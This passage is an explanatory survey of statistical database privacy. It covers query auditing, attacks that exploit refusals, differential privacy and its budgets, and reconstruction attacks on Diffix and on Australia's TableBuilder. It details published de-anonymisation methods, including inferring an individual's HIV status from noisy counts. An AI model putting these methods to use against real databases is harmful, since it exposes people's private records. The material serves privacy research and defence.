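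The highest earner is equally likely to be any of the four, so the attack reveals a salary in half of the groups. On average, that is one employee in eight, or 125 of the 1,000. With groups of *g*, the attacker learns (*g* − 2)/*g*² of the salaries on average, which is largest when *g* is 4. If the system also has a minimum group size of *k*, the attacker learns at most 1/(4*k*) of the salaries on average, or one in 80 when *k* is 20.

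With yes-or-no data, an attacker can recover nearly every value. Dinur and Nissim gave the original version of this attack in 2003. The attacker puts the people in some order and asks for the count in each neighbouring pair. The auditor refuses if the count is 0 or 2, because it would reveal both people's values, and answers if the count is 1, which is safe. The attacker therefore learns from each response whether the two neighbours have the same value.

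Suppose again that Adams and Cook have a disease and that Baker and Dodd don't, and add Engel and Flynn, who are also healthy:

| Group | True count | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Adams, Baker | 1 | 1 |
| Baker, Cook | 1 | 1 |
| Cook, Dodd | 1 | 1 |
| Dodd, Engel | 0 | Denied |
| Engel, Flynn | 0 | Denied |

Only two databases fit these replies. Either Adams and Cook are ill and the other four are healthy, or the reverse. The attacker now asks how many of Adams, Engel and Flynn are ill. The auditor's record contains only the three answers, which give no information about Engel or Flynn, so a count of 1 looks harmless and the auditor releases it. But the attacker knows from the refusals that Engel and Flynn are alike and that Adams is different. The one ill person must be Adams, so the attacker now knows all six values.

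For *n* people, the first *n* − 1 questions reduce the 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible databases to two. If the auditor has refused at least two of the pairs and answered at least one, a final question can decide between the two databases. This condition is almost certain to hold in a large database with a good mixture of values.

Kleinberg and colleagues' cautious auditor for yes-or-no data leaks in the same way, because it uses the true values to check that everyone would still have a partner. If the first question to a large hospital database is about two patients, this auditor refuses exactly when they are both ill or both healthy.

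### Refusing some safe questions at random

An auditor could try to hide why it refuses questions by also refusing some safe ones at random. Suppose it refuses half of the safe questions and stores each decision, so that repeating a question doesn't help. A refusal for Dodd and Engel then no longer proves that they are alike. If half of all patients are ill, the refusal only raises the odds that they are alike from even to two to one.

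But an answer of 1 still proves that two people differ, so the attacker can succeed using only the answers. If the attacker asks about Adams and Dodd and about Adams and Engel, the auditor has a one in four chance of answering both questions. If it does, Dodd and Engel both differ from Adams, so they must be alike. The attacker can use any other ill patient in place of Adams. With 20 ill patients, the chance that this method fails with all of them is (3/4)<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.3 percent.

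The attacker can therefore still sort a large hospital's patients into two sets by asking about every pair. If the disease is uncommon, the larger set contains the healthy patients. Honest researchers lose half of their safe answers, while the attacker only has to ask more questions.

### Decisions that the questioner could have predicted

Kenthapadi and colleagues instead required that the decision itself carry no information about the data. Suppose someone has asked questions *q*<sub>1</sub>, …, *q*<sub>*t*</sub> and received replies *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>, some of which may be denials. An auditor with access to the dataset must decide whether to answer *q*<sub>*t*+1</sub>. The auditor is simulatable if a second procedure, the simulator, can make the same decision from the questions and the earlier replies alone. If the auditor uses random numbers, the simulator's decisions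 need only be statistically or computationally indistinguishable from the auditor's.

The questioner could run the simulator before asking, so a denial is not news. Exactly the same databases are possible after it as before.

An auditor that answers every question is simulatable but not safe. A safe auditor must be simulatable and must also never release a compromising answer. Its decision can't depend on which database is real, so it must deny a question if the answer would compromise someone in any database that fits the history. In the opening example, the three numbers could all be 5, so such an auditor refuses to give the maximum even if they are really 1, 4 and 10.

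Audit Expert, which decides based only on who is in each group, already met the definition, as did the limit on overlap. But both meet it only if the questioner knows who is in each group. When questions select people by description, even a minimum group size can leak information. If the college has a minimum of two and refuses a question about female professors of computer science, the questioner learns that either at most one person fits the description or at least eleven do.

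### An auditor for maximums

A maximum could be any real number, so an auditor can't try every possible answer. Kenthapadi and colleagues showed that it needs to try only 2*l* + 1, where *l* is the number of groups already answered that share members with the new group. The auditor tests those groups' *l* answers, a value midway between each answer and the next, one value below them all and one above them all. These are enough because whether the new answer would reveal anybody's value depends only on its rank among the old ones.

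For each candidate answer, the auditor first checks whether some database is consistent with both that answer and the history. If so, it checks whether the answer would reveal anyone's value. It denies the query if even one such answer would.

Suppose the college has said that the highest salary among Adams, Baker, Engel and Hayes is $20,000. There is one old answer, so the auditor tests three candidates. Here are the results for two possible next questions:

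| Candidate answer | Adams, Baker, Engel | Adams, Baker, Cook, Flynn |
|---|---|---|
| $19,000 | Hayes must earn $20,000 | Either Engel or Hayes earns $20,000 |
| $20,000 | No salary revealed | No salary revealed |
| $21,000 | Impossible | Either Cook or Flynn earns $21,000 |
| Decision | Deny | Answer |

The first question is the second step of the attack on groups of four. The auditor now refuses it no matter who earns the most, so the attacker learns nothing. The second question is safe because the new group replaces two of the original four people. The auditor gives the true answer, $25,000, and the questioner can't tell whether Cook or Flynn earns it.

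### Accepting a small risk

For yes-or-no data, this approach would refuse every query, as would any safe auditor that doesn't use the true values. Sums have the same problem when values have known limits. If nobody's income can be negative, a total of zero reveals that every income in the group is zero, and the auditor can't rule out such a total without checking the true values.

Kenthapadi and colleagues therefore proposed a second definition of compromise, based on probability. It assumes that the values come from a known distribution. Suppose each person's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that interval is split into ten equal ranges. For every person and range, the auditor takes the probability that the value lies in that range, given the answers, and divides it by the probability before any questions. The answers are safe if every ratio stays between 1 − *λ*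 and 1/(1 − *λ*). With *λ* = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.25.

If two people's values, each between 0 and 1, sum to 1.9, both must be at least 0.9. The probability that the first value is in the top range, 0.9 to 1, rises from 0.1 to 1, a ratio of 10. If the sum is exactly 1, each value is still equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so all the ratios are 1.

The definition also fixes the number of questions, *T*, and an acceptable risk, *δ*. Whatever strategy an attacker uses, the probability that any ratio goes outside its limits during the *T* questions must be at most *δ*.

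To decide on a question without consulting the real data, the auditor draws many random datasets that fit the history. It calculates the answer in each and checks whether releasing that answer would be safe. If more than about *δ*/(2*T*) of the datasets give an unsafe answer, the auditor denies the question. As far as the questioner knows, the real dataset is another random draw, so any answer the auditor releases is unlikely to be unsafe. The threshold is half of *δ*/*T* to allow for sampling error, which keeps the risk for each question to at most *δ*/*T* and the total risk over all *T* questions to at most *δ*. The questioner could run the same procedure, so the auditor is simulatable.

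With *δ* = 5 percent and *T* = 100, the auditor answers a question only if at most one random dataset in 4,000 would give an unsafe answer. If *λ* is still 0.2 and the first question asks for the sum of two people's values, about 96 percent of random datasets would give an unsafe answer, so the auditor refuses. For a sum over 1,000 people, the share is about one in 100,000 by a rough calculation, so the auditor answers. Even the first question must cover about 700 people to get an answer.

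Sampling is practical for sums because the datasets that fit a list of totals form a convex region, and polynomial-time methods can draw random points from such regions. These methods also work for other log-concave distributions, including the normal and exponential. With yes-or-no data, even finding one dataset that fits a list of counts can be NP-hard.

The guarantee depends heavily on the assumed distribution. Incomes, for instance, often have a long upper tail that no log-concave distribution fits. The auditor also has to know what the attacker believes at the start. Someone who already knows that Dodd earns the same as Baker, or that Lord is a student, doesn't start from the auditor's distribution and may learn far more than *λ* allows from an answer that the auditor classes as safe.

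Similar reasoning applies when a policy limits how confident someone may become about a secret. The slides for *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* describe a system that rejects a question if the answer would raise an attacker's probability for the true secret above 0.15. Suppose a person's age is equally likely to be any of 20 values, and someone asks whether it is between 24 and 28. A "yes" leaves five ages with a probability of 0.2 each, while a "no" leaves fifteen with about 0.07 each. If the system rejected the question only when the truth was "yes", the rejection would reveal the "yes". The system in the slides therefore checks the limit for every possible secret, and rejects this question whatever the person's age is.

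### What safe refusals cost

A simulatable auditor may refuse a question because of a danger that rarely exists. Three real salaries are very unlikely to be equal, but once the college has released their total, the auditor can never release their maximum. A better algorithm can't avoid this, because for a given history, any simulatable auditor that rules out exact compromise must refuse at least these questions.

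How often an auditor must deny queries depends a great deal on the kind of query. *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* (Nabar, Marthi and colleagues, 2006) introduced a way to analyse this, and found that an auditor for sums can answer with few denials when the database is large. The result covers only exact compromise.

Denials are rare at first. Suppose the values are unbounded, the auditor has answered *t* sums about *n* people, and the next group is equally likely to be any of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible groups. In Audit Expert's terms, the new answer can reveal Dodd's value only if the new row is a combination of the *t* recorded rows and a row with a single 1 in Dodd's column. At most 2<sup>*t*+1</sup> such combinations consist entirely of zeros and ones, so the probability that the new answer reveals somebody's value is at most *n* × 2<sup>*t*+1</sup>/2<sup>*n*</sup>. For 1,000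 people, the probability of even one denial in the first 980 questions is less than 0.2 percent.

After about 1,000 random questions, the auditor refuses almost every new one, because it can never release more than 999 independent totals. Real questions aren't random, and the auditor may refuse one much sooner. Someone who asks for the payroll total and then for the total without one department is refused the second total if that department has only one employee.

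If the auditor keeps one log for all users, it is simulatable only for someone who knows the whole log. A user who hasn't seen the other users' questions and answers can't predict its decisions. Suppose one user learns that the highest salary among Adams, Baker, Engel and Hayes is $20,000, and another then asks for the highest among the first three. The auditor refuses, and the second user can infer that someone has probably asked about an overlapping group.

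Some later auditors are designed to refuse less often by controlling what a denial reveals instead of requiring it to reveal nothing. In the opening example, an auditor could announce that it will give the maximum only if it is above 6. It would then answer for 1, 4 and 10, and refuse for 5, 5 and 5. A refusal would show that the largest number is between 5 and 6, but it would not reveal any exact value, because the numbers could also be 4, 5 and 6 in any order. However, it would also show that all three numbers are between 3 and 6, which could be a partial compromise under a stricter definition.

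*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes an auditor that works out what each denial reveals and uses this in later decisions. It can handle mixtures of sums, maximums, minimums and deviations. In the attack on yes-or-no data, a record of past disclosures that included the two refusals would have shown that the final count was dangerous. But the auditor also has to make sure that a refusal doesn't itself reveal someone's data.

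*Simulatable Auditing in Micro-Databases* (Deng, 2010) applied simulatable auditing to systems that release tables of individual records with some details removed or made less precise. A user may ask for several versions of the same table, and refusing to release one can reveal something about the records, just as refusing to give a maximum can.

### Refusing compared with lying

As early as 1983, Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet investigated how a system that answers questions from a database of facts might reveal a secret by refusing to answer. They proved that one of their rules for refusing was safe even if the user knew which facts the system was meant to hide.

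Biskup and Weibert's *Refusal in Incomplete Databases* describes a rule that uses the same idea as a simulatable auditor. In its example, a database about job applicants may reveal that someone doesn't have cancer, but not that someone does. If the system refused to answer only when an applicant had cancer, every refusal would reveal the cancer. The system therefore keeps a log of what the user knows and checks both possible answers to each query against it. It refuses if either answer would let the user deduce a secret, whichever answer is true.

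Many real databases also have gaps, so the correct answer to a query may be "I don't know". Biskup and Weibert show that the system can't always give this answer safely, because a user might work out that the database would lack a certain fact only if some secret were true. Their rule adds three kinds of refusal to the obviously necessary ones, and they prove that no safe system of this type can use fewer.

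*No-Go Theorems for Data Privacy* (Studer, 2020) gives a general framework for such conflicts. In Studer's terms, a system is "truthful" if it never lies, and "minimally invasive" if it withholds or changes an answer only when the true answer would cause a breach or a contradiction. It is "repudiating" if its replies could always have come from a database in which none of the secrets hold. A truthful system can't be both minimally invasive and repudiating. For example, if it refuses to say whether an applicant has cancer only when the answer is "yes", the refusal could not have come from a database in which the applicant does not have cancer.

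A system that is willing to lie can answer "no" when asked about a secret. The user sees nothing unusual, whereas a refusal always shows that the system is hiding something. But the lies must be consistent. If the user already knows that an applicant has either cancer or AIDS, and both are secret, then answering "no" to cancer implies that the applicant has AIDS, and answering "no" to both contradicts what the user knows. A system that only lies must therefore prevent users from ever learning that at least one of several secrets is true, even if this doesn't reveal which one.

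Biskup and Bonatti combined the two methods. Their system tells the truth when that is safe, and lies when only the true answer would reveal a secret. It refuses to answer when both the true and the false answer would reveal one, as with the applicant who must have one of the two diseases. The refusal depends only on the log and the list of secrets, so it reveals nothing about which disease the applicant has. The combination can distort fewer answers than either method alone. Work on withholding less continues, for instance in *Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies* (Bonatti, Cima and colleagues, 2025).

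Whether lying is acceptable depends on what people do with the answers. Biskup and Weibert note that doctors and nurses need reliable information to choose the right medication. After a refusal, they at least know to look elsewhere, but they might act on a false answer.

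## Limits on total leakage in place of case-by-case judgement, from 2006

*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006), by Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, described a way to protect a database by adding random noise to every answer. The amount of noise depends on how much any one person's record could change the true answer. The system keeps track of how much it has revealed so far, instead of judging whether each new answer would reveal something.

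### The definition

Differential privacy compares pairs of databases that are identical except that one contains an extra person's record. A procedure *M* satisfies *ε*-differential privacy if, for every such pair *D*<sub>1</sub> and *D*<sub>2</sub>, taken in either order, and every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*D*<sub>1</sub>) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>*ε*</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D*<sub>2</sub>) ∈ *S*].

The number *ε* is the privacy loss. If *ε* is 0.1, one person's presence can make any output at most 1.105 times as likely. If *ε* is 1, the factor is 2.7, and if *ε* is 10, it is about 22,000. *Differential Privacy for Databases* (Near and He, 2021) mainly uses a looser definition, which adds a small number *δ* to the right-hand side. *δ* is roughly the probability that the loss exceeds *ε*, so it should be far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the database.

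### One noisy count

The employer learned a new recruit's medical condition from the health insurer's two exact counts, 417 and 418. Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most 1, and this maximum is called the sensitivity of the question. To achieve *ε*-differential privacy, the insurer can add noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. The distribution's scale is the sensitivity divided by *ε*, so it is 10 when *ε* is 0.1. The noise then changes the count by less than 7 half of the time, and by less than 30 in 95 percent of cases.

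Suppose the insurer releases 409 in place of 418, and the employer already knows that exactly 417 of the other staff have the condition. If the recruit has it too, the noise must have been −9. If not, it was −8, which is e<sup>0.1</sup> = 1.105 times as likely as −9. The answer is therefore weak evidence that the recruit doesn't have the condition, which is false. No answer could be stronger evidence either way, because changing the true count by 1 changes the size of the noise needed to explain the answer by at most 1. An employer who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely can become at most 52.5 percent sure of either.

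A real employer would not know the other count and would have to ask for it too. The difference between the two noisy answers has a typical error of 20, but the true difference is only 1. Averaging 10,000 such pairs would cut the error to 0.2, so the number of answers still needs a limit.

### How losses add up

The probability of getting two particular answers is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. One person's record can change each of these by a factor of at most e<sup>*ε*</sup>, so it can change the product by a factor of at most e<sup>2*ε*</sup>. In general, *k* answers at *ε* each leak at most *kε* in total. This limit is 0.2 for the employer's pair and 10 for 100 answers. If the insurer sets a privacy budget of 1, the employer can get five pairs of answers, and the average of the five differences still has a typical error of about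 9.

Simple addition gives the total leakage if every answer leaks as much as it can in the same direction. But almost half of the answers to the employer's question would point the wrong way, as 409 did, and partly cancel the others. At *ε* = 0.1, the evidence from one answer is at most 0.1 in either direction and averages only about 0.005. After 100 answers, the total is about 0.5, give or take 1, so a total near 10 is extremely unlikely.

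Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan turned this into a theorem in 2010, known as advanced composition. In the sharper form that Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022) give in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, *k* answers at *ε* each cost at most

*ε*√(2*k* ln(1/*δ*)) + *kε*(e<sup>*ε*</sup> − 1)/(e<sup>*ε*</sup> + 1),

with a failure probability of *δ*. Here are the results for *ε* = 0.1 and a *δ* of one in a million:

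| Answers | Simple addition | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 400 | 40 | 12.5 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 102.5 |

For 30 answers or fewer, simple addition gives a lower figure for total leakage than advanced composition, and the system can use whichever is lower. Going from 100 answers to 400 roughly doubles the total under advanced composition, because the term proportional to √*k* dominates. By 10,000 answers the term proportional to *k* is nearly as large, though it stays small if *ε* is smaller. With *ε* = 0.01, the total for 10,000 answers is 5.8, the same as for 100 answers with *ε* = 0.1. The noise on each answer at *ε* = 0.01 has a scale of 100, which is √*n* for a database of 10,000 people. Dinur and Nissim's reconstruction attack stops working at errors of that size.

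### Adaptive questions and outside knowledge

The multiplication argument holds even if the questioner chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. Each answer has fresh noise, and one person's record can change the probability of that answer by a factor of at most e<sup>*ε*</sup>.

The insurer also doesn't have to guess what the employer knows. The two databases in the definition are identical apart from one record, so the guarantee holds even against someone who knows every other record. Near and He also point out that no calculation on a differentially private answer can make it less private, unless the calculation uses further information from the private data. Future releases from other sources may reveal things themselves, but the insurer's answers will still have changed the odds by no more than the stated factor.

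Older techniques lack this property. Under *k*-anonymity, for example, a publisher makes the entries in a table less precise until nobody can be told apart from a group of similar people. Near and He note that even if one such table protects people well, someone may be able to pick out individuals by combining two tables made from the same data.

### When a refusal is harmless

If the insurer's budget is 1 and every answer uses 0.1 of it, the eleventh question is refused no matter who is in the database or how ill they are. The employer could have predicted the refusal, so the decision is simulatable. When several people share a budget, a refusal may show one of them that the others have been asking questions. But if the others have seen only noisy answers, their choices reveal nothing beyond what those answers had already leaked.

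A system loses this protection if it uses the records to set the amount of noise. Individual differential privacy, which Soria-Comas and colleagues proposed in 2017, is meant to hide only the differences between the actual database and databases that differ from it by one record. The system can then base the noise on how much changing one record would alter the answer in the actual data, which is often very little.

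In a contrived example of the danger, the employer asks for a number that is a billion if at least *t* staff have the condition and zero otherwise. Suppose the true count is 418. When *t* is 300, no single change could alter the answer, so the system adds hardly any noise and the reply is close to a billion. When *t* is 418 or 419, one change could alter the answer by a billion, so the reply is wildly wrong. No other count would produce wildly wrong replies at both values. The employer can find the exact count among 1,000 staff with about ten questions by halving the range each time. At *ε* = 0.001 per question, the recorded loss is about 0.01. Ordinary differential privacy would add enormous noise for every *t*, and the employer would learn almost nothing.

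*Reconstruction Attacks on Aggressive Relaxations of Differential Privacy* (Protivash, Durrell and colleagues, 2024) went much further, showing that an attacker can reconstruct any dataset of more than two people while keeping the recorded loss as close to zero as they like. The attack works even if the system always adds some noise and never announces how much.

### Costs chosen along the way

The theorems above assume that the number of answers and the privacy loss from each are fixed in advance, which is not how real analysts work. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, give the example of someone who keeps asking for noisy counts until one exceeds a threshold. The work might end after three answers or after 3,000, so nobody can state the total loss beforehand.

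Rogers and colleagues proposed two tools, the privacy filter and the privacy odometer. A filter halts the work before the total privacy loss exceeds a fixed limit. An odometer sets no such limit and gives a running upper bound on the loss so far. With either tool, adding up the limits on each answer's loss still gives a valid total, but applying the advanced composition formula to whatever limits have been used so far does not, because the questioner can choose when to stop. The formula may fail with a probability of only *δ* after exactly 100 answers, but someone who can stop at any point has many chances to do so when the noise happens to hide unusually little.

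They found a filter whose bound on total privacy loss is nearly as tight as that of advanced composition, though with worse constants. For odometers, they proved that the bound must be looser by a factor that grows with the number of people *n* like √(log log *n*), which is still below 2 for a billion people. This extra looseness disappears when *δ* is much smaller than 1/*n*, as it normally is.

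Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, found a simpler rule. They measure loss with Rényi differential privacy, which takes an average of a power of the probability ratio instead of its maximum. With this measure, a filter can add up the losses from successive answers and halt before the total exceeds the budget. The proof offsets the evidence gained from each answer by the loss counted for it, and shows that the resulting balance never rises on average. This remains true even if the questioner decides when to stop based on what has happened so far.

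Their filter can also keep a separate budget for each person. If a hospital releases noisy counts of various diagnoses, a patient with two of them uses up budget only for those two counts, however many the hospital releases. When a patient's budget runs out, the system leaves that patient out of later calculations, so later counts become too low if many patients have been excluded. The hospital also has to keep the budgets secret, since anyone who saw a patient's budget fall after a count of schizophrenia cases would know the diagnosis.

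Whitehouse and colleagues then built a filter that matches advanced composition, including the constants. It adds up the squares of the costs, and permits another answer as long as

√(2 ln(1/*δ*) × sum of squares) + ½ × sum of squares

would stay within the budget. With a budget of 5.8 and a *δ* of one in a million, the sum of squares can reach about 1. An analyst could take 100 answers at 0.1, or take 50, decide that the rest need to be more accurate, and take 12 more at 0.2.

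They also designed three odometers. The best choice depends on when the analyst expects to stop, since a limit that is tight early on must be looser later. One odometer, set to work from the first answer with a loss of 0.1, limits the total loss to 6.6 after 100 such answers. The filter's limit is lower, at 5.8, because its budget was fixed at the start.

More recently, researchers have studied whether filters can waste less of the budget. A single number such as *ε* is a crude summary of what an answer leaks, and software can now calculate the full distribution of the loss. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* that a filter can break the privacy guarantee if it simply combines these exact distributions and halts when the result exceeds the budget. Suppose neither of two kinds of question, A and B, is more revealing than the other in every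 respect, and the budget has room for either A followed by A or A followed by B. Someone who sees the first answer before picking the question that suits them better can learn more than either fixed sequence allows.

The failure is limited for the common symmetric kinds of noise, where the true loss exceeds the intended one by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. Regehr and colleagues also offer a safe alternative. After each answer, it replaces the remaining budget with a new one that can't exceed the old budget when combined with that answer's exact privacy loss. When each question uses little of the budget, one version permits on average about 1.57 times as many questions as an earlier filter of the same type.

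A filter might also use the answers themselves. *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) considers a process in which each release usually leaks nothing but occasionally leaks something. A filter that uses the answers can allow releases until the first real leak, while one that uses only the list of procedures run must account for leaks that may already have happened. The first filter can allow arbitrarily many more releases than the second. But the paper also shows that some natural rules based on the answers fail, because when they stop depends on what the answers revealed.

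### Paying only for positive replies

A researcher wants to know whether any of 1,000 possible side effects of a drug affected more than 200 patients in a hospital database. Releasing all 1,000 counts with a total privacy budget of 1 would require noise with a scale of 1,000 on each count if the privacy losses are simply added, or about 170 under advanced composition. The sparse vector technique, which Dwork and Roth trace to work by Dwork, Naor, Reingold, Rothblum and Vadhan, needs far less noise.

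The system adds noise to the threshold once, with a scale of 2/*ε*, and keeps the noisy threshold secret. It then adds fresh noise to each count, with a scale of 4/*ε*, and replies only "below" or "above". It stops at the first "above". The limit on total leakage is *ε*, whether the system replied "below" once before stopping or 999 times.

Adding or removing one patient changes each count by at most 1. Raising the noisy threshold by 1 would therefore keep every count that was below it still below it, so a single shift in the threshold's noise is enough to preserve all the negative replies. That shift changes the probability by a factor of at most e<sup>*ε*/2</sup>. To keep the final reply "above", the noise on that one count may have to be 2 higher, which contributes another factor of at most e<sup>*ε*/2</sup>.

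With *ε* = 1, there is at least a 95 percent chance that every reply is correct, except possibly those about side effects that affected between 150 and 250 patients. If the researcher wants to continue after an "above", the system draws a new noisy threshold and adds another 1 to the total privacy loss. Releasing the count itself adds more. The method therefore keeps the total low only when positive replies are rare.

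### Objections to budgets

Some researchers find it intolerable that a hospital that has used up its privacy budget must refuse every further question about those data, including one that might save lives. Defenders of budgets reply that the limit comes from the mathematics of reconstruction, and that a system without a budget reaches it without detecting it. The hospital can also plan ahead by publishing a noisy table, which anyone can then query indefinitely without using more of the budget, but the table will be accurate only for the kinds of question its designers had in mind.

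Separate questioners can pool their answers. If ten researchers each have a budget of 1, together they may cause a loss of 10. A shared budget prevents this, but one heavy user can exhaust it for everybody. Pooling does less damage here than under auditing with separate logs, because the loss can never exceed the sum of the budgets. Regehr and colleagues cite proofs that, for all the common forms of differential privacy, answering several people at once causes no more privacy loss than answering them in turn, so one running total can cover them all. But if an insurer, a hospital and a tax office hold data on the same person, their losses also add up, and usually nobody tracks that total.

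It is also hard to say what *ε* should be. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that someone has a condition, and the insurer's noise limits how far the answers can shift the odds between having it and not having it:

| Total *ε* | Highest probability the employer can reach |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 5.8 | about 77% |
| 10 | 99.6% |

The mathematics doesn't determine which row is acceptable. Adam and Wortmann's administrators had the same difficulty choosing how close an estimate of someone's income could be to the true figure. *ε* has the advantage of covering all the answers together, whatever method the attacker uses. But a large *ε* gives only a weak guarantee, even though the actual leak is usually much smaller than the limit.

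Differential privacy does not protect facts that hold for a whole population. In Near and He's example, a study finds that everyone over 50 enjoys tennis, and a reader infers that a particular 52-year-old does. The reader could have inferred this even if that person had stayed out of the study, so it doesn't count as a privacy loss under differential privacy. Preventing such inferences would prevent the study from finding anything out. People may still object to them, for example when an insurer learns from a study that people like them tend to fall ill.

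Secrets that several people share fall in between. Near and He give the rule that a guarantee of *ε* for one person becomes *kε* for a group of *k*. At *ε* = 0.1, a family of four has a guarantee of 0.4, while 100 colleagues with a common secret have a much weaker 10. The guarantee weakens in the same way for one person with many records if the designers protect single records instead of people. A patient with 20 hospital visits would then have a guarantee of 2 instead of 0.1.

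The noise affects small groups most. At *ε* = 0.1 the typical error in a count is 14, which is negligible for 10,000 patients but makes a count of eight useless. The noisy count would be negative more than a fifth of the time. The noise can distort totals even more. If the college decides in advance that no salary exceeds $50,000, one person can change the payroll by that much, so the noise has a scale of $500,000, more than twice the true payroll of $194,000.

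Critics regard this as a serious defect, and it is one source of the dispute over the US Census Bureau's use of noise. Defenders answer that an accurate figure for very few people is close to a personal record, as Dodd's case showed. A hospital can still decide that a rare disease matters enough to use half its budget on one accurate count. With a total budget of 1, that would reduce the typical error to about 3 and leave half the budget for all other questions.

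## Reconstruction attacks on working systems, 2017–2026

In December 2017 Aircloak, a company that sold privacy software, began offering up to $5,000 to anyone who could extract personal data through its product Diffix. Diffix added a little noise to its answers about private databases but set no privacy budget, so customers could ask as many questions as they liked. Dinur and Nissim's theorem implies that this combination is unsafe, but the theorem assumes an attacker can ask about random groups, and Diffix restricted what people could ask. Aircloak gave contestants access to five datasets through Diffix, along with complete copies for checking their results.

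### Noise tied to the question

If someone asks Diffix how many men aged 37 live in ZIP code 48828, the question has three conditions. *When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) explains that for each condition, Diffix adds two random numbers to the count, one static and one dynamic, each with a typical size of 1. The static number depends only on the wording of the condition, so repeating the question produces the same error. The dynamic number also depends on exactly which people meet all the conditions. With six numbers added, the count is typically off by about 2.4.

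Diffix's developers explain in *Diffix-Birch* (2018) that static noise defends against averaging and dynamic noise against differencing. If two groups differ by one person, subtracting one count from the other cancels most of the static noise. The dynamic noise doesn't cancel, because the groups have different members, and it hides that person. Diffix also withholds small counts, using a threshold that varies randomly around four.

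### Recovering every loan

Cohen and Nissim entered the contest and chose a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank. They wanted to know which loans had status "C". Their linear program needed counts for random groups of loans. Diffix adds noise for every condition in a query, so using many conditions to describe a random group would have produced a very noisy answer.

They got around this by doing arithmetic on the clients' ID numbers. One of their questions doubled each ID, raised the result to the power 0.7, and kept the client if the third decimal digit was below 5. An ID of 2000 gives 332.2324, so that client is included, while 2001 gives 332.3487 and is excluded. By varying the multiplier, the power and the digit, they obtained 3,500 groups that were random enough, each from one short condition.

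The noise on these counts had a typical size of 4. For the 73 loans with IDs between 2000 and 3000, the linear program got every status right. It did the same for three other ranges, with 110, 130 and 142 loans, using 3,500 questions for each. The noise was below √*n* in all four ranges (√*n* is about 8.5 for 73 loans and 12 for 142), but the explicit bound of 16*E*² mistakes gives no guarantee for databases this small.

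It also used more questions than necessary. In simulations with 100 records and the same noise, about 1,150 questions were enough for 95 percent accuracy. With 2,550 questions, accuracy fell below 95 percent only when the typical noise reached 7.

The attackers needed to know which client IDs were in use, and an outsider might not. Cohen and Nissim therefore simulated an earlier step, using the same method to find which of 100 possible IDs were in use. It found 11 of the 12 IDs in use and made no false identifications.

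### Using the noise as evidence

Gadotti and colleagues attacked the dynamic noise instead. Two questions that select exactly the same people get the same dynamic noise for every condition they share. The amount of noise left after subtracting one answer from the other is therefore evidence about whether the two groups are identical.

In their example, the attacker knows that Bob is the only 37-year-old in ZIP code 48828 and wants to find out whether he has HIV. The attacker asks for two counts:

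- people in 48828 who don't have HIV
- people in 48828 who don't have HIV and are not 37

If Bob has HIV, he is in neither group, so the groups are identical and everything cancels except the two random numbers for "not 37". The difference is then typically within about 1.4 of zero. If Bob doesn't have HIV, he is in the first group only, so the true difference is 1, and six random numbers remain, with a typical total of 2.4. One pair of questions is weak evidence, but the attacker can make more pairs by leaving out the ZIP code instead of the age, or by counting people who do have HIV. The attack was right 89.4 percent of the time on an artificial dataset that suited it, when the attacker knew five facts about each person.

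In a second, much stronger version, the attacker adds a dummy condition that excludes nobody, such as "age is not 150", and repeats the pair of queries with many different dummies. If Bob has HIV, the dummies' noise cancels and the difference is the same each time, say 1.3, 1.3 and 1.3. Otherwise the difference varies, perhaps 2.8, −0.9 and 3.4. If Diffix rounds its answers, the attacker looks for differences that are nearly equal, and adds several dummies at once to make the variation larger.

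Gadotti and colleagues tested this attack on four real datasets. They could attack at least 93 percent of the people in each, with an accuracy between 93.3 and 97.1 percent, using a median of 304 questions per person. A version designed to use fewer questions needed at most 32 per person and could attack 55.4 percent of people, with 91.7 percent accuracy.

Diffix's withheld answers helped the attacker choose targets. Before targeting Bob, the attacker asks how many people match everything the attacker already knows about him. Gadotti and colleagues assume that Diffix returns zero when a group is too small, so a zero suggests that few people share Bob's details and that he is a suitable target.

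### Aircloak's response

Aircloak reported that only two teams had succeeded in its contest and that it had fixed both problems. Cohen and Nissim describe the fixes as new restrictions on the query language. They had not examined these restrictions when they published. Such restrictions can block particular arithmetic on client IDs without changing the relation between noise, the number of questions and accuracy.

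According to *Diffix Elm* (2022), a later version restricts attackers further by no longer letting users specify which people go into a count. The developers tested a version of Cohen and Nissim's attack in which the attacker knows everyone's identifying details and forms groups from pieces of text in the columns containing those details. By their own assessment, the system is strongly anonymous under the criteria of EU data protection law. Aircloak had earlier reported that the French data protection authority considered the 2018 version anonymous by EU standards, but Gadotti and colleagues disagreed.

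### Averaging away bounded noise

The Australian Bureau of Statistics lets the public build tables from census data with an online tool called TableBuilder. The tool protected the data by bounded perturbation, adding to each count an error that averages zero and never exceeds a fixed size, which may be secret. Asghar and Kaafar (2019), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, showed how to remove such errors by averaging the responses to different queries that have the same true answer. Their attacks need no background knowledge about anyone.

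Suppose that 14 people in a town have a certain occupation and that errors never exceed 2. The attacker doesn't ask for the 14 directly, because repeating a question may only repeat its error. The attacker can instead ask for two parts of the group and add them:

| Split | True counts | Counts given | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, women | 8, 6 | 9, 4 | 13 |
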